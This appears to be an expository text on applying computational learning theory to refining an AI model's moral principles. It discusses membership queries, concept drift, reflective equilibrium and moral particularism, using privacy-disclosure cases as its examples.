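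Developers have reason to use both targeted search and random testing. Targeted search finds errors to correct, and testing the corrected draft on fresh random cases gives an estimate of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

### Cases that people cannot judge

So far, the people consulted have been able to give a verdict on every case that testers find. An early experiment with membership queries failed because people could not do this. In 1992 Lang and Baum tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with an algorithm that constructed images and asked people to label them. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical query showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people gave very inconsistent answers. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes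 many of the images as artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbol.

The search for counterexamples to a principle can run into the same difficulty. Once a draft handles the easy cases correctly, any remaining counterexamples are hard cases, and testers may have to invent increasingly strange situations to find them. Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of a woman, and the copy asks for medical records that only she may see. People may not know whether the copy should get them, because nobody has ever needed to decide whether such a copy counts as the same person.

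But a strange case isn't always hard to judge. If an alien asks for a man's address and says it plans to eat him, everyone will say "forbidden". And some realistic cases are very hard. For example, a man with early dementia agreed last year that his daughter could always know where he is, but now he objects on some days. The blur was both artificial and close to a boundary, but a moral case can be one without the other. Keeping the cases realistic therefore rules out artificial ones, but not ones close to a boundary.

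Settles describes two ways to keep the cases realistic. The learner can watch a stream of real cases and decide which ones to ask about, or choose the most informative cases from a large pool. In his example, a program learns to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. Its accuracy was 81% after 30 verdicts on posts it chose because it was unsure of them, and 73% after 30 verdicts on random posts. For a developer, the pool might be past requests on which two drafts disagree. These cases can help the developer choose between the drafts, but they can't serve as the random sample for the final test.

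A learner can also ask about slightly changed versions of cases it has already seen, in the hope that people will still find them natural. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) studies such queries, limiting how many features each one can change. Changing one feature at a time is enough to learn some rules with several alternative grounds, if clear examples of each ground are common enough. For many other classes, including finite automata, even queries that change up to $n^{0.99}$ of a case's $n$ features don't help. Restricting membership queries to realistic cases can therefore remove much of their power.

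### Letting the judge answer "unclear"

Another response is to let some cases go without a verdict. Learning theorists use the term "incomplete oracle" for an oracle that may decline to answer. In the version proposed by Angluin and her colleagues, the oracle answers each membership query either correctly or with "I don't know", and it repeats its answer if asked about the same case again. An adversary chooses which cases go unanswered. Angluin and her colleagues give efficient learners for lists of conditions and for rules with a fixed number of alternative grounds, but the time these learners need can grow with the number of unanswered cases. Learners can tolerate many more unanswered cases when those cases are chosen at random.

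In these results, the learner can succeed without being right about every case. Angluin and colleagues call a rule "nonstrictly" correct if it agrees with the target on every case except possibly some that the oracle declined to judge. They reason that if nobody can say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the final rule classifies it.

This argument is persuasive for digits, but an assistant may actually have to respond to the dementia patient's daughter. A rule could disclose his whereabouts every time or never, and be nonstrictly correct either way. Unclear cases also weaken the random test. If people can't judge 20% of requests, the developer needs to draw about 461 to get 369 verdicts. A draft that passes is probably wrong on at most 1% of the requests people can judge, but its behavior on the other 20% is untested. A draft passes more easily when people answer "unclear"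 more often.

Frazier and others proposed a model in 1994 in which, as Angluin and colleagues describe it, the learner must reproduce a division of cases into permitted, forbidden and unclear. The teacher may not decline to judge a case if its other answers already imply the verdict. Suppose some of the people consulted apply the list {C, H}, while others also require N, that the recipient needs the information. They agree that sharing is permitted when C, N and H all hold, and that it is forbidden when C or H fails. When C and H hold but N doesn't, as in the birthday case, the answer is "unclear". The developer can then specify what the assistant should do in such cases, such as asking the man whether his colleagues may know his birthday. If a draft simply shares the birthday, it now gets the case wrong, and testers can report the case as a counterexample.

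## The assumption that the target is fixed

People who give a clear verdict on every case may still change their minds later. Premise 1 of the convergence argument excludes this by assuming a single target that stays the same from the first verdict to the last. Whether this assumption is reasonable for a moral principle depends on what the developer is trying to find.

### What the target could be

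The target could be the moral truth. Suppose there is a fact about when an assistant may give out someone's address that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The target then stays fixed even if everyone changes their mind. A new search tool might make stalking easier and so change how much harm is foreseeable in a case, but the rule itself can stay the same. However, the people consulted can report only what they believe. They may all be wrong in the same way, so the developer can't be sure that any verdict agrees with the target.

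The target could instead be the judge's present dispositions, meaning the verdicts the judge would give today if asked about each case. A sincere and attentive verdict can hardly be wrong about those dispositions. But dispositions change with experience, including the experience of answering questions. A judge who has just thought about the former partner's request may be warier of the next one. The developer could fix the target as the judge's dispositions on a particular date, such as 1 March, but nobody could query them after that day.

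Many people would rather have an assistant follow the verdicts the judge would give after reflecting with the relevant facts and enough time. This target is fixed only if reflection leads to the same verdicts regardless of the order in which the judge considers things. Today's verdict is evidence about the target, but the judge might withdraw that verdict after thinking longer.

The target could also be whatever an authorised body has decided, as when a group at OpenAI approves the text of the Model Spec. This reading fits the theorems best. A decision stays in force until the body changes it, changes are usually dated, and the body's authority makes its verdicts correct by definition. But there is no target for cases the body hasn't decided, and convergence would show only that the developer has found out what the body decided, which may be morally wrong.

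When someone changes their mind, which premise fails depends on what we take the target to be. Suppose a judge permits a disclosure in March and forbids an identical one in June. If the target is the judge's present dispositions, it has changed, and premise 1 is false. If the target is the moral truth, it hasn't changed, so one of the two verdicts was wrong and premise 3 is false.

### When a principle can overturn a verdict

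In exact learning, the learner always rejects a rule that conflicts with a verdict. When the verdict on the former partner's request is "forbidden", the learner must give up {C}. In ethics, people often reason in the other direction as well. If a well-supported principle conflicts with a verdict, they may decide that the verdict was wrong.

The philosopher John Rawls described both directions. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he began with the considered judgments of competent people and looked for principles that would reproduce them. He left out judgments people had reached by consciously applying a principle, since using those to test the principle would be circular. But he also counted it in a principle's favour if people who saw that it conflicted with one of their judgments decided the judgment was wrong.

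In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the end of this process *reflective equilibrium*. People sometimes revise a principle and sometimes a judgment, until the two agree. He contrasted this with physics, where an astronomer who dislikes an accurate theory of the planets can't change how they move. Someone who discovers the principle behind a moral judgment may change the judgment.

Suppose the people consulted start with these five verdicts:

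| Case | Conditions that hold | First verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The former partner asks for the address | C | Forbidden |
| The colleagues ask for the birthday | C, H | Permitted |
| The acquaintance asks about the film | H | Forbidden |
| The courier asks for the delivery address | C, N, H | Permitted |
| A journalist checking a harmless story needs a phone number that its owner agreed to share | C, N, H | Forbidden |

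The same conditions hold for the courier and the journalist, so every one of the 16 lists gives the same verdict on both. No list fits all five verdicts, and the version space is empty. People seeking reflective equilibrium can continue. They might notice that {C, H} accounts for the other four verdicts, suspect that they simply dislike journalists, and withdraw the fifth. (They might also decide that the developer's four conditions leave out something important about journalists, which would be a fault in the hypothesis class.)

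Withdrawing verdicts is an advantage, since in exact learning a single wrong verdict can remove the target for good. But the same group, with the same initial reactions, can now reach a different principle if the cases come in a different order. Suppose the group at first revises its principle to fit the verdicts, choosing the shortest list that works, but once at least three verdicts support the principle, it keeps the principle and overturns any verdict that conflicts with it. If the cases come in the order of the table, the group reaches {C, H} after the film and then overturns its verdict on the journalist. If the address, film and journalist come first, all three verdicts are "forbidden", and the shortest list that fits them is {L}, which permits sharing only when a life is in danger. The group then overturns its verdicts on the birthday and the courier.

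Exact learning assumes a target that exists before the first proposal and doesn't depend on what the learner proposes. In reflective equilibrium, however, the final verdicts depend partly on which principle people were considering when they gave them. One can therefore argue that refining principles in this way has no independent target. There would then be no separate rule to compare the result with, and "convergence" would mean only that people have stopped revising. A group could stop at once by declaring every inconvenient verdict a mistake.

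Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that considered verdicts still constrain the outcome. Rawls treated some of them, such as the verdicts that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as provisional fixed points that any acceptable theory has to fit. A group that withdrew every verdict it found inconvenient would no longer be expressing its moral views.

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun build this constraint into a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). A position consists of a theory and a set of commitments, which here are a principle $p$ and the current verdicts $v$. If $v_0$ is the set of initial verdicts, the model gives the position a score of the form

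$$Z(v, p) = \alpha_A\,A(v, p) + \alpha_S\,S(p) + \alpha_F\,F(v, v_0),$$

where the weights add up to 1. *Account*, $A$, measures how well the principle fits the current verdicts. *Systematicity*, $S$, rewards a principle that covers a lot with little. *Faithfulness*, $F$, measures how well the current verdicts respect the initial ones. The process alternates between two steps. It first chooses the best principle for the current verdicts, judged by account and systematicity, and then the best verdicts for that principle, judged by account and faithfulness. It ends when neither step changes anything.

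A much simpler score shows how the weights matter. It gives each list one point for every initial verdict it contradicts and $\lambda$ points for every condition it contains. For the five verdicts above, {C, H} contradicts only the verdict on the journalist and scores $1 + 2\lambda$. Every list with one condition contradicts two verdicts and scores $2 + \lambda$. The empty list permits everything, so it contradicts all three refusals and scores 3. If $\lambda$ is less than 1, {C, H} has the lowest score, whatever order the cases came in. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the empty list has the lowest score.

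So the initial verdicts constrain the result, but they single out one rule only once people have decided how much weight to give simplicity. A developer can reduce this dependence by asking which verdicts people would keep no matter what principle they were shown. If they would never give up their verdicts on the address, the birthday and the film, then {C, H} is the only list left, and the learning theorems apply to those verdicts as before. If people hold few verdicts that firmly, the theorems apply to little.

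### Abrupt changes, announced and unannounced

If the target can change without limit, no bound exists. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) gives the example of a target that switches at random between "permit everything" and "forbid everything" before each case. Past verdicts then give no information about the next one, and no learner can expect to be right more than half the time. An adversary that chooses the target after seeing the prediction can make every prediction wrong. Equivalence queries don't help, because the oracle can switch to the opposite rule after each proposal and always have a counterexample.

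Now suppose that the target changes only $s$ times and someone announces each change, as an authorised body might. The learner can start again from scratch after every announcement. The target is fixed between announcements, so a learner with a mistake bound of $M$ makes at most

$$(s + 1)M$$

mistakes in total. For the sixteen lists and three amendments, this is $4 \times 4 = 16$. If an amendment can replace the list with any other, no learner can guarantee fewer, because an adversary can force four mistakes in each period.

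When amendments are small, the learner doesn't need to start from scratch. Suppose it has already identified the old list and knows that each amendment adds or removes exactly one condition. Only four lists are then possible, and a learner that uses halving makes at most two more mistakes.

Unannounced changes are harder because the learner doesn't know when to start again. Halving can discard a rule long before it becomes the target. The weighted majority method keeps every rule, but it may react very slowly. If it halves a rule's weight after each error, a rule that has been wrong 100 times has a weight of $2^{-100}$. If that rule then became the target, the rule that previously had the most weight would have to make about 100 errors before the two had equal weight. Helmbold and Long report that Littlestone and Warmuth addressed this by setting a lower limit on the weights. With a limit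 of one thousandth of the largest weight, about ten errors are enough. The resulting mistake bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of changes.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proved a sharper result. An "expert" can be any source of predictions, such as one of the sixteen lists. Imagine that someone with hindsight divides a sequence of $\ell$ cases into $s + 1$ segments and picks the best of $n$ experts for each. The learner's additional loss, compared with this ideal division, is at most on the order of

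$$s \log n + s \log\frac{\ell}{s}.$$

The two terms correspond to the two things the learner doesn't know, which are the rule in each segment and the times of the changes. A version of the halving argument shows where they come from. Treat every possible history of the target as a single rule. With exactly $s$ changes, there are $\binom{\ell-1}{s}$ ways to place the changes and $n(n-1)^s$ ways to choose the rules. Halving over all these histories makes at most

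$$\log_2\left[\binom{\ell - 1}{s}\,n(n-1)^s\right]$$

mistakes. For the sixteen lists and three changes, this is 43 mistakes in 1,000 requests and 72 in a million, compared with 16 if someone announces the changes. Not knowing the dates is costly, but the cost rises slowly with the number of requests.

The halving argument is impractical because even 1,000 requests involve about nine trillion histories. Herbster and Warmuth's algorithms need only one weight per expert. After each case, the simplest one moves a small part of every expert's weight to the others, so an expert whose weight has fallen can regain it quickly. When the loss on each case is at most 1, another of their algorithms has a bound in which the total loss of the ideal division replaces $\ell$, so the additional loss no longer depends on the number of cases.

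Bounds of this kind were known for only one other class, the one Littlestone designed Winnow to learn. *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001) extended the approach to weighted combinations of experts.

### Slow drift

Moral opinion may also change gradually, without any moment at which one rule replaces another. Helmbold and Long model this with random cases from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $c_t$ is the target for case $t$, they require

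$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[c_t(x) \neq c_{t+1}(x)\right] \le \Delta,$$

so that the target's verdict changes on at most a share $\Delta$ of cases at each step. They point out that it would be unreasonable to expect the learner's rule to converge, since the target may move after every case. The aim is to keep the chance of a mistake on each new case below some $\epsilon$.

Their method uses only the most recent cases and predicts with the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. If $d$ is the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the method succeeds as long as the drift rate is at most a constant times

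$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{d \ln(1/\epsilon)}.$$

They also prove that for some classes no learner can tolerate drift faster than a constant times $\epsilon^2/d$, even with unlimited computing power. One such class is the set of rules that permit a case when each of several measurements falls within a given range.

The square in these formulas arises because the target moves while the learner collects cases. To reach an error rate of $\epsilon$, the learner needs roughly $d/\epsilon$ cases, and in that time a target drifting at rate $\Delta$ moves by up to $\Delta d/\epsilon$. To keep this movement below $\epsilon$, the drift rate must be below about $\epsilon^2/d$.

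Suppose the cut-off for the probability of harm falls by 0.01 percentage points after each request, and requests are spread evenly over all probabilities. If the developer uses the last 1,000 verdicts, the oldest ones reflect a cut-off that was 10 points higher. The last ten verdicts are all up to date, but they may leave a gap of about 10 points in which the cut-off could lie. With the last 100, the oldest verdicts are out of date by about one point, and the gap is also about one point. An assistant that tracks the cut-off this way will keep making mistakes on one or two requests in a hundred for as long as the drift continues.

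A developer can't slow down moral change, but can ask for verdicts more often. Helmbold and Long note that their bounds can be read as showing how often a learner has to sample. If opinion moves at a steady pace, collecting verdicts four times as often cuts the drift between consecutive verdicts to a quarter, which allows roughly half the error rate. The developer doesn't need to know the drift rate in advance, although choosing how many recent cases to use amounts to a guess about it.

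The guarantee has two weaknesses when applied to moral principles. It measures change by the share of cases affected, so a reversal on rare but serious cases counts as slow change. If one request in 10,000 concerns someone who has reported harassment, the target verdict on all such requests could reverse in a single step with $\Delta = 0.0001$. The model also assumes that an adversary fixes the whole sequence of targets before any cases arrive. But the people who judge an assistant's conduct may also use the assistant, and its answers may change their views. The target would then depend on what the learner does.

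### Extending precedent and overruling it

Braverman and colleagues prove that their bound of $2d + 1$ proposals on average still holds if the target changes during the exchange, as long as each new target agrees with every counterexample given so far. The bound still requires a symmetric generator of counterexamples.

After each counterexample, the environment may replace the target with any rule left in the version space. The original proof still holds because it applies to each round separately. In each round, the learner has an even chance of progress whichever remaining rule is the target, even if the target was different in the previous round.

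A mistake bound proved for a fixed target still holds when the target changes several times, as long as the last target agrees with all the verdicts given along the way. The learner has then seen exactly what it would have seen if the last target had been in place from the start.

Courts do something similar when they extend precedent. A judge may form a view on a new kind of case, or change an unstated view, without contradicting any earlier decision. Suppose the only verdicts so far are that the assistant may not share the address or the film. A judge who privately favoured {C, H} might come to think that the recipient must also need the information, which makes the target {C, N, H}. Both lists forbid sharing either one, so the learner has nothing to revise. If the judge had already permitted sharing the birthday, the same change of mind would overrule that decision, and the theorem would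 no longer apply.

As the learner makes progress, the judge has fewer lists it can adopt without overruling an earlier decision. In the original run, only {C, H} was left after the film.

The condition keeps the target fixed only on the counterexamples the learner received. If a draft handled a kind of request correctly for years, nobody reported a counterexample of that kind, so the target may change on those requests even though people have come to rely on the draft. The theorem also covers changes only until the environment accepts a proposal. If the judge adopts a new rule the following week, the exchange has to start again.

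### A judge who adds a condition

The method of striking out conditions can go wrong when a judge overrules a precedent. The learner starts with the full list, and the judge's rule is {C, H}. After permitting the birthday, the judge comes to think that nobody should receive personal information unless they need it.

| Judge's rule | Case | Conditions that hold | Learner's list | Prediction | Verdict | Correction |
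|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {C, H} | The courier asks for the delivery address | C, N, H | {C, N, H, L} | Forbidden | Permitted | Strike out L |
| {C, H} | The colleagues ask for the birthday | C, H | {C, N, H} | Forbidden | Permitted | Strike out N |
| {C, N, H} | A neighbour asks for a birthday that a woman agreed to share | C, H | {C, H} | Permitted | Forbidden | None available |
| {C, N, H} | A classmate asks for a birthday that a student agreed to share | C, H | {C, H} | Permitted | Forbidden | None available |

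The learner can never recover, because to reach {C, N, H} it would have to put N back, and the method only removes conditions. However many verdicts it receives, it will wrongly disclose information every time someone asks for it without needing it, and all its remaining mistakes will be disclosures.

Winnow can fail in the same way. Once it sets a condition's weight to zero, later doublings can't restore the weight, because twice zero is still zero.

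The method can follow a judge who becomes more permissive. If the judge's rule had instead gone from {C, H} to {C}, the learner would have wrongly forbidden some disclosure that might cause harm, struck out H and reached the new target. The method cannot follow a judge who becomes stricter, which is awkward for a developer because people may tighten a rule precisely when they discover a harm they had overlooked.

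The developer can at least detect the problem. If the target is fixed and in the class, and the verdicts are correct, a learner that strikes out conditions never permits anything the target forbids. A single wrong permission therefore proves that at least one of these premises is false. In the table, the learner wrongly permits the neighbour's request. If the developer then restores the full list of conditions and discards the old verdicts, the learner will reach {C, N, H} after one more mistake, on the next case like the courier's.

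But the alarm doesn't show which premise failed. The judge may have changed their mind, or given a careless verdict on either the neighbour or the colleagues. The neighbour's request may also differ from the colleagues' in a way that none of the four conditions captures. Starting again is the right response if the judge changed their mind, but if the verdict on the neighbour was a slip, it throws away good evidence because of one bad answer.

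### Telling change from noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how people's moral verdicts change over several days. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including the patient's child dependents, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

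Each session contained 60 comparisons, and participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

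When participants saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. People who weighed more features changed their answers more often.

A changed answer could be a slip, so Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how each person decided. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12). Two models fitted to 60 answers each will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. But if the person were equally careless in every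 session, the models would differ about as much after two days as after eight, so the decline in agreement over time is some evidence of real change.

The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures. The two largest groups were the 147 people who were stable in both their answers and their models, and the 153 who were stable in neither. The stable group came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. In the unstable group, the importance of individual features kept shifting. However, the measure of this shift adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only rise, and random answers would make it rise too.

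Models trained to predict each person's choices did so less accurately for the unstable group than for the stable group. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for one type of model trained on individuals, and 5 points higher for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently from one day to the next.

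The clearest sign of change comes from training a model on one session and testing it on later ones. For the unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Random answers at a constant rate would have produced more errors overall but no upward trend. Growing boredom could produce such a trend, and the study can't rule it out. The participants were also members of the public judging hypothetical patients over only days, so the study offers little guidance on how the moral views of a company's advisers might change over several years.

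Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preferences, their later ones or some combination. They argue that the answer depends on why the preferences changed. The choices alone don't show why the stable group relied increasingly on a few features. People might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they might have been tired and stopped reading the other features, which would favour the earlier answers.

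If people are merely inconsistent, the developer should keep every answer and use the most common one, but if they have changed their minds, the old answers are misleading and the developer should discard them, as Helmbold and Long's method does. Suppose a judge permitted three birthdays last year and has forbidden two this month. A majority vote over all five verdicts would permit the next one, while a learner that uses only this month's verdicts would forbid it.

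Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons and pointing out their inconsistencies. The developer could show the judge all five birthday verdicts together. If the judge replies that last year they hadn't considered whether the recipients needed to know, the developer can delete the three old verdicts and put N back on the list without waiting for more cases. If the judge sees no difference between the requests and can't say which answer is right, the later date alone is a weak reason to prefer this month's verdicts.

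## The assumption that the target is among the rules considered

Even if a judge never changes their mind or makes a mistake, revision can fail if the judge's rule has a form that the developer didn't allow for. Premise 2 of the convergence argument rules this out by assuming that the target is in the hypothesis class.

### An exception that no list can express

Let the target now be "the person consented and no harm is foreseeable, or a life is in danger" ($(C \wedge H) \vee L$). The verdicts in the original run stay the same, because no life is in danger in any of those three cases. In the fourth case, the paramedic asks about an unconscious man's allergies.

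| Case | Conditions that hold | Verdict | Lists left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The former partner asks for the address | C | Forbidden | 14 |
| The colleagues ask for the birthday | C, H | Permitted | {H} and {C, H} |
| The acquaintance asks about the film | H | Forbidden | {C, H} |
| The paramedic asks about the allergies | N, H, L | Permitted | None |

After the film, only the list {C, H} is left, and a developer who trusts premise 2 would conclude that it is the target. But {C, H} forbids telling the paramedic about the allergies, so his request rules it out too and leaves the version space empty.

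Three correct verdicts are enough to eliminate all 16 lists. A list that permits both the birthday and the paramedic's request can contain only conditions that hold in both cases. H is the only such condition, so the list is either {H} or empty, and either one would wrongly permit the film.

The halving algorithm now has no rules left for its majority vote. The learner that strikes out conditions removes C after the paramedic's request, which leaves {H}. It then wrongly tells the acquaintance about the film, and its method gives it no way to correct the mistake. A learner that proposes lists to an equivalence oracle will receive counterexamples forever.

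With the paramedic, the developer has recorded the right features but allowed too few ways of combining them. In the earlier case of the courier and the journalist, the problem was instead an unrecorded feature, which could have made correct verdicts look contradictory.

### The cost of a larger class

Considering all 65,536 rules on the four conditions would make premise 2 true again, because one of them is the target, but the learner then couldn't generalise at all. For any kind of case that nobody has judged yet, exactly half of the remaining rules permit sharing and the rest forbid it. An adversary can therefore make the learner wrong on each of the 16 kinds of case in turn, so the best mistake bound is $\log_2 65{,}536 = 16$.

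With 30 conditions, the bound is 30 for single lists and $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, for arbitrary rules. The bounds for other classes fall in between. At one verdict a minute, 1.07 billion verdicts would take one person about 9,000 years of full-time work.

| Form of the rule | Mistakes the best learner may need with 30 conditions |
|---|---|
| One list of conditions | 30 |
| Up to two alternative lists | At most 60 |
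| Up to ten alternative lists | At most 300 |
| Points for each condition, compared with a threshold | At most 900 |
| Any rule in which every condition counts in favour of sharing | At least 155 million |
| Any rule at all | 1.07 billion |

The figures of 60, 300 and 900 come from the halving argument. The 60, for instance, comes from there being at most $2^{60}$ ways to choose two lists. The figure of 155 million is the number of cases in which exactly 15 of the 30 conditions hold. In none of these cases do all the conditions of another hold, so a verdict on one implies nothing about the rest.

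The new target needs only two lists, {C, H} and {L}. If the developer had allowed for two lists, the class would have contained this target, and the learner would have made at most 60 mistakes instead of 30. But people might later recognise a third ground for sharing, and then a fourth. A class large enough to be sure of containing the target may be too large to learn.

The developer can also start with a small class and move to a larger one whenever the version space empties. Starting with one list and moving to two leads to at most $30 + 60 + 1 = 91$ mistakes, where the extra one is the mistake that may empty the first version space. For a target that needs ten lists, the same calculation gives 1,659. This is a sensible policy. As in Gold's model, revision will end, but nobody can say when. The developer doesn't know how many lists the target needs and so can't announce a limit on mistakes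 in advance.

### Do moral rules have a compact form?

Moral particularists doubt that any manageable set of principles captures what is right. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of this view, bases it on the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature which counts in favour of one action may count against another or not matter at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of illegality, which is often a reason against an act but can be a reason for it when someone is protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

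Consent can vary in the same way. If a man obtained a woman's signature by threatening her, her signed consent is a warning about him and counts against giving him her address. The developer could require that nobody obtained the consent by threats. The encyclopedia entry describes adding conditions to promises in the same way. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or the promise was made under duress, and so on, with "no obvious stopping point". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that exceptions often have their own exceptions.

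Particularists also object that the finished principle wouldn't state a reason. The absence of duress allows a promise to count as a reason, but isn't itself a reason to keep the promise. The finished principle would therefore only guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in it. This matters if a principle is supposed to explain why an act is right, but much less for exact learning, where the rule only has to give the right verdict on every case.

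How hard the target is to learn depends on how many combinations of features need separate treatment, so holism alone doesn't show that it is hard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, generalists, who defend moral principles, reply that reasons could vary with context in a way that principles can codify. For example, "Consent counts in favour unless someone obtained it by threats" is a short principle, even though the relevance of consent varies. A learner may need 155 million verdicts even if all 30 conditions always count in favour of sharing.

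Generalists and particularists usually accept that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way. If so, there is a function from complete descriptions to verdicts, and a particularist can accept that the target is a rule in the learning theorist's sense. But neither side counts such a function as a moral principle, partly because it may be an enormous list of separate possibilities. The class of all such functions is certain to contain the target, but a learner that considers every function in it can't generalise from the cases it has seen to any others.

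Shelly Kagan's essay "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) questions the narrower assumption that each morally relevant factor contributes a fixed amount and the verdict depends on the total. Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one factor, such as whether someone kills or lets die, and draw a general conclusion about how much that factor matters. Kagan objects that the factor may interact with others, for instance by multiplying their effect, so its importance in one pair of cases may not carry over to another.

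Points can express the new target if consent and the absence of foreseeable harm earn one point each, danger to life earns two, and sharing requires at least two. But suppose danger to life justifies sharing only if the recipient needs the information, as in the earlier rule with two grounds.

1. The rule permits sharing when only C and H hold, and when only N and L hold. Each pair must therefore reach the threshold, so all four conditions together are worth at least twice the threshold.
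2. It forbids sharing when only C and L hold, and when only N and H hold. Each of these pairs must fall short, so all four conditions together are worth less than twice the threshold.

No assignment of points can satisfy both requirements, but the rule is still easy to state as two lists, so Kagan's objection rules out only one kind of compact class. Particularists who deny that any finite formula combines reasons into a verdict make a much stronger claim. According to the encyclopedia entry on the debate, Selim Berker argues that this denial leaves them with no clear account of what it means for a reason to "count in favour".

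H. L. A. Hart identified a different problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general rules "open texture". Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee, so somebody has to choose when such a case arises.

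Suppose a man's AI agent agrees on his behalf to release his address. People may have no settled view on whether he has consented. Enlarging the hypothesis class doesn't help, because until someone decides, there is no verdict for a rule to match or for revision to discover. The decision may then extend the target without contradicting past verdicts, a change that Braverman and colleagues' theorem allows.

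### What people's moral competence implies

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral patterns exist. Our moral judgments respond to descriptive information. In their example, we judge an act wrong because it breaks a promise, then right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Since we learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, they conclude that there must be a pattern in the descriptive facts for us to pick up.

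Their opponents include particularists who hold that morality is "shapeless", meaning that right acts have nothing in common that we could describe without moral terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that this conflicts with the platitude that predicates apply because of how things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) explains their objection and offers a limited defence of the shapeless view.

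Particularists can also explain competence without a single pattern. Dancy compares moral competence to knowing the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without deriving both uses from one core meaning. Similarly, an experienced judge knows several ways cruelty can matter and looks for them in each new case. Other philosophers reply that moral skill can be real and still fail in entirely new circumstances, so it doesn't require a principle that covers every case.

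Learning theory supports part of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. If any rule could be the right one, verdicts on past cases would imply nothing about new ones. So people who reliably judge new cases correctly must be relying on something that favours some rules over others, even if they are unaware of it.

But a small class doesn't have to consist of short rules. Suppose the class contains just two tables, each listing a verdict for all 1.07 billion kinds of case, with every verdict chosen by coin toss. A single case on which the tables differ is enough to identify the target, so the class has Littlestone dimension 1. Yet almost certainly neither table has a description much shorter than the table itself. People's ability to learn from a few examples is therefore evidence that they consider few alternatives, but not that the right alternative has a short description. If people share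 a moral sensibility through biology and upbringing, a few examples might bring a newcomer into agreement with everyone else even though no text could do so.

This leaves room for written principles that are incomplete rules. According to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy accepts that a principle can be a "reminder" of the sort of importance a property can have. A reminder can be short because the reader supplies what it leaves out.

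### How the reader helps to fix the class

A principle in natural language expresses a rule only under an interpretation, and this affects which rules the developer is really considering. Let $P$ be the set of texts that the developer might write, and let $I(p)$ be the rule that interpreter $I$ takes text $p$ to express. The hypothesis class is then

$$\mathcal{H}_I = \{I(p) : p \in P\},$$

which depends on the interpreter as well as on the texts.

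For a literal reader, the sixteen lists express sixteen rules, none of which is the new target. Another reader might assume that saving a life takes priority over privacy, and so understand "share only if the person consented and no harm is foreseeable" as permitting the assistant to tell the paramedic about the allergies. For that reader, {C, H} expresses exactly the new target.

The same sixteen texts express only nine rules for this reader, who adds an exception for emergencies to each of the eight lists without L and takes all eight lists with L to mean "share only if a life is in danger". Halving therefore makes at most three mistakes. But if the target were the original rule, with no exception for emergencies, none of the sixteen texts would express it to this reader.

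Leaving an exception unstated is convenient when the reader supplies the right one. But the developer may not know the exception is there, and someone who objects to it can't find it in the text. Another reader might add an exception for cases where a person's job is at stake. Experiments have found that interpreters of the same AI principle disagree. A developer who replaces one model with another may therefore change the rule even if the wording of the principle stays the same.

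Any principle can look correct if it leaves enough to the reader's judgment. "Share information whenever sharing it is right" never needs revision, because it is true whatever the target is, but it is useless to a reader who doesn't already know when sharing is right. Principles that use words such as "harmful" or "appropriate" also rely on the reader's judgment, though less. Revising such a principle case by case can improve it only if the developer tests it with the interpreter that will apply it.

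### Doing nearly as well as the best available rule

When the target may lie outside the class, a learner can still aim to do nearly as well as the best rule inside it. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated learners that chose their own questions but whose class did not contain the target. At most, these learners found the best rule in the class, which still made many errors.

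The learner's *regret* after $T$ cases is the number of mistakes it has made beyond those of the best rule:

$$\text{regret} = \left|\{t : \hat{y}_t \neq y_t\}\right| - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\{t : h(x_t) \neq y_t\}\right|.$$

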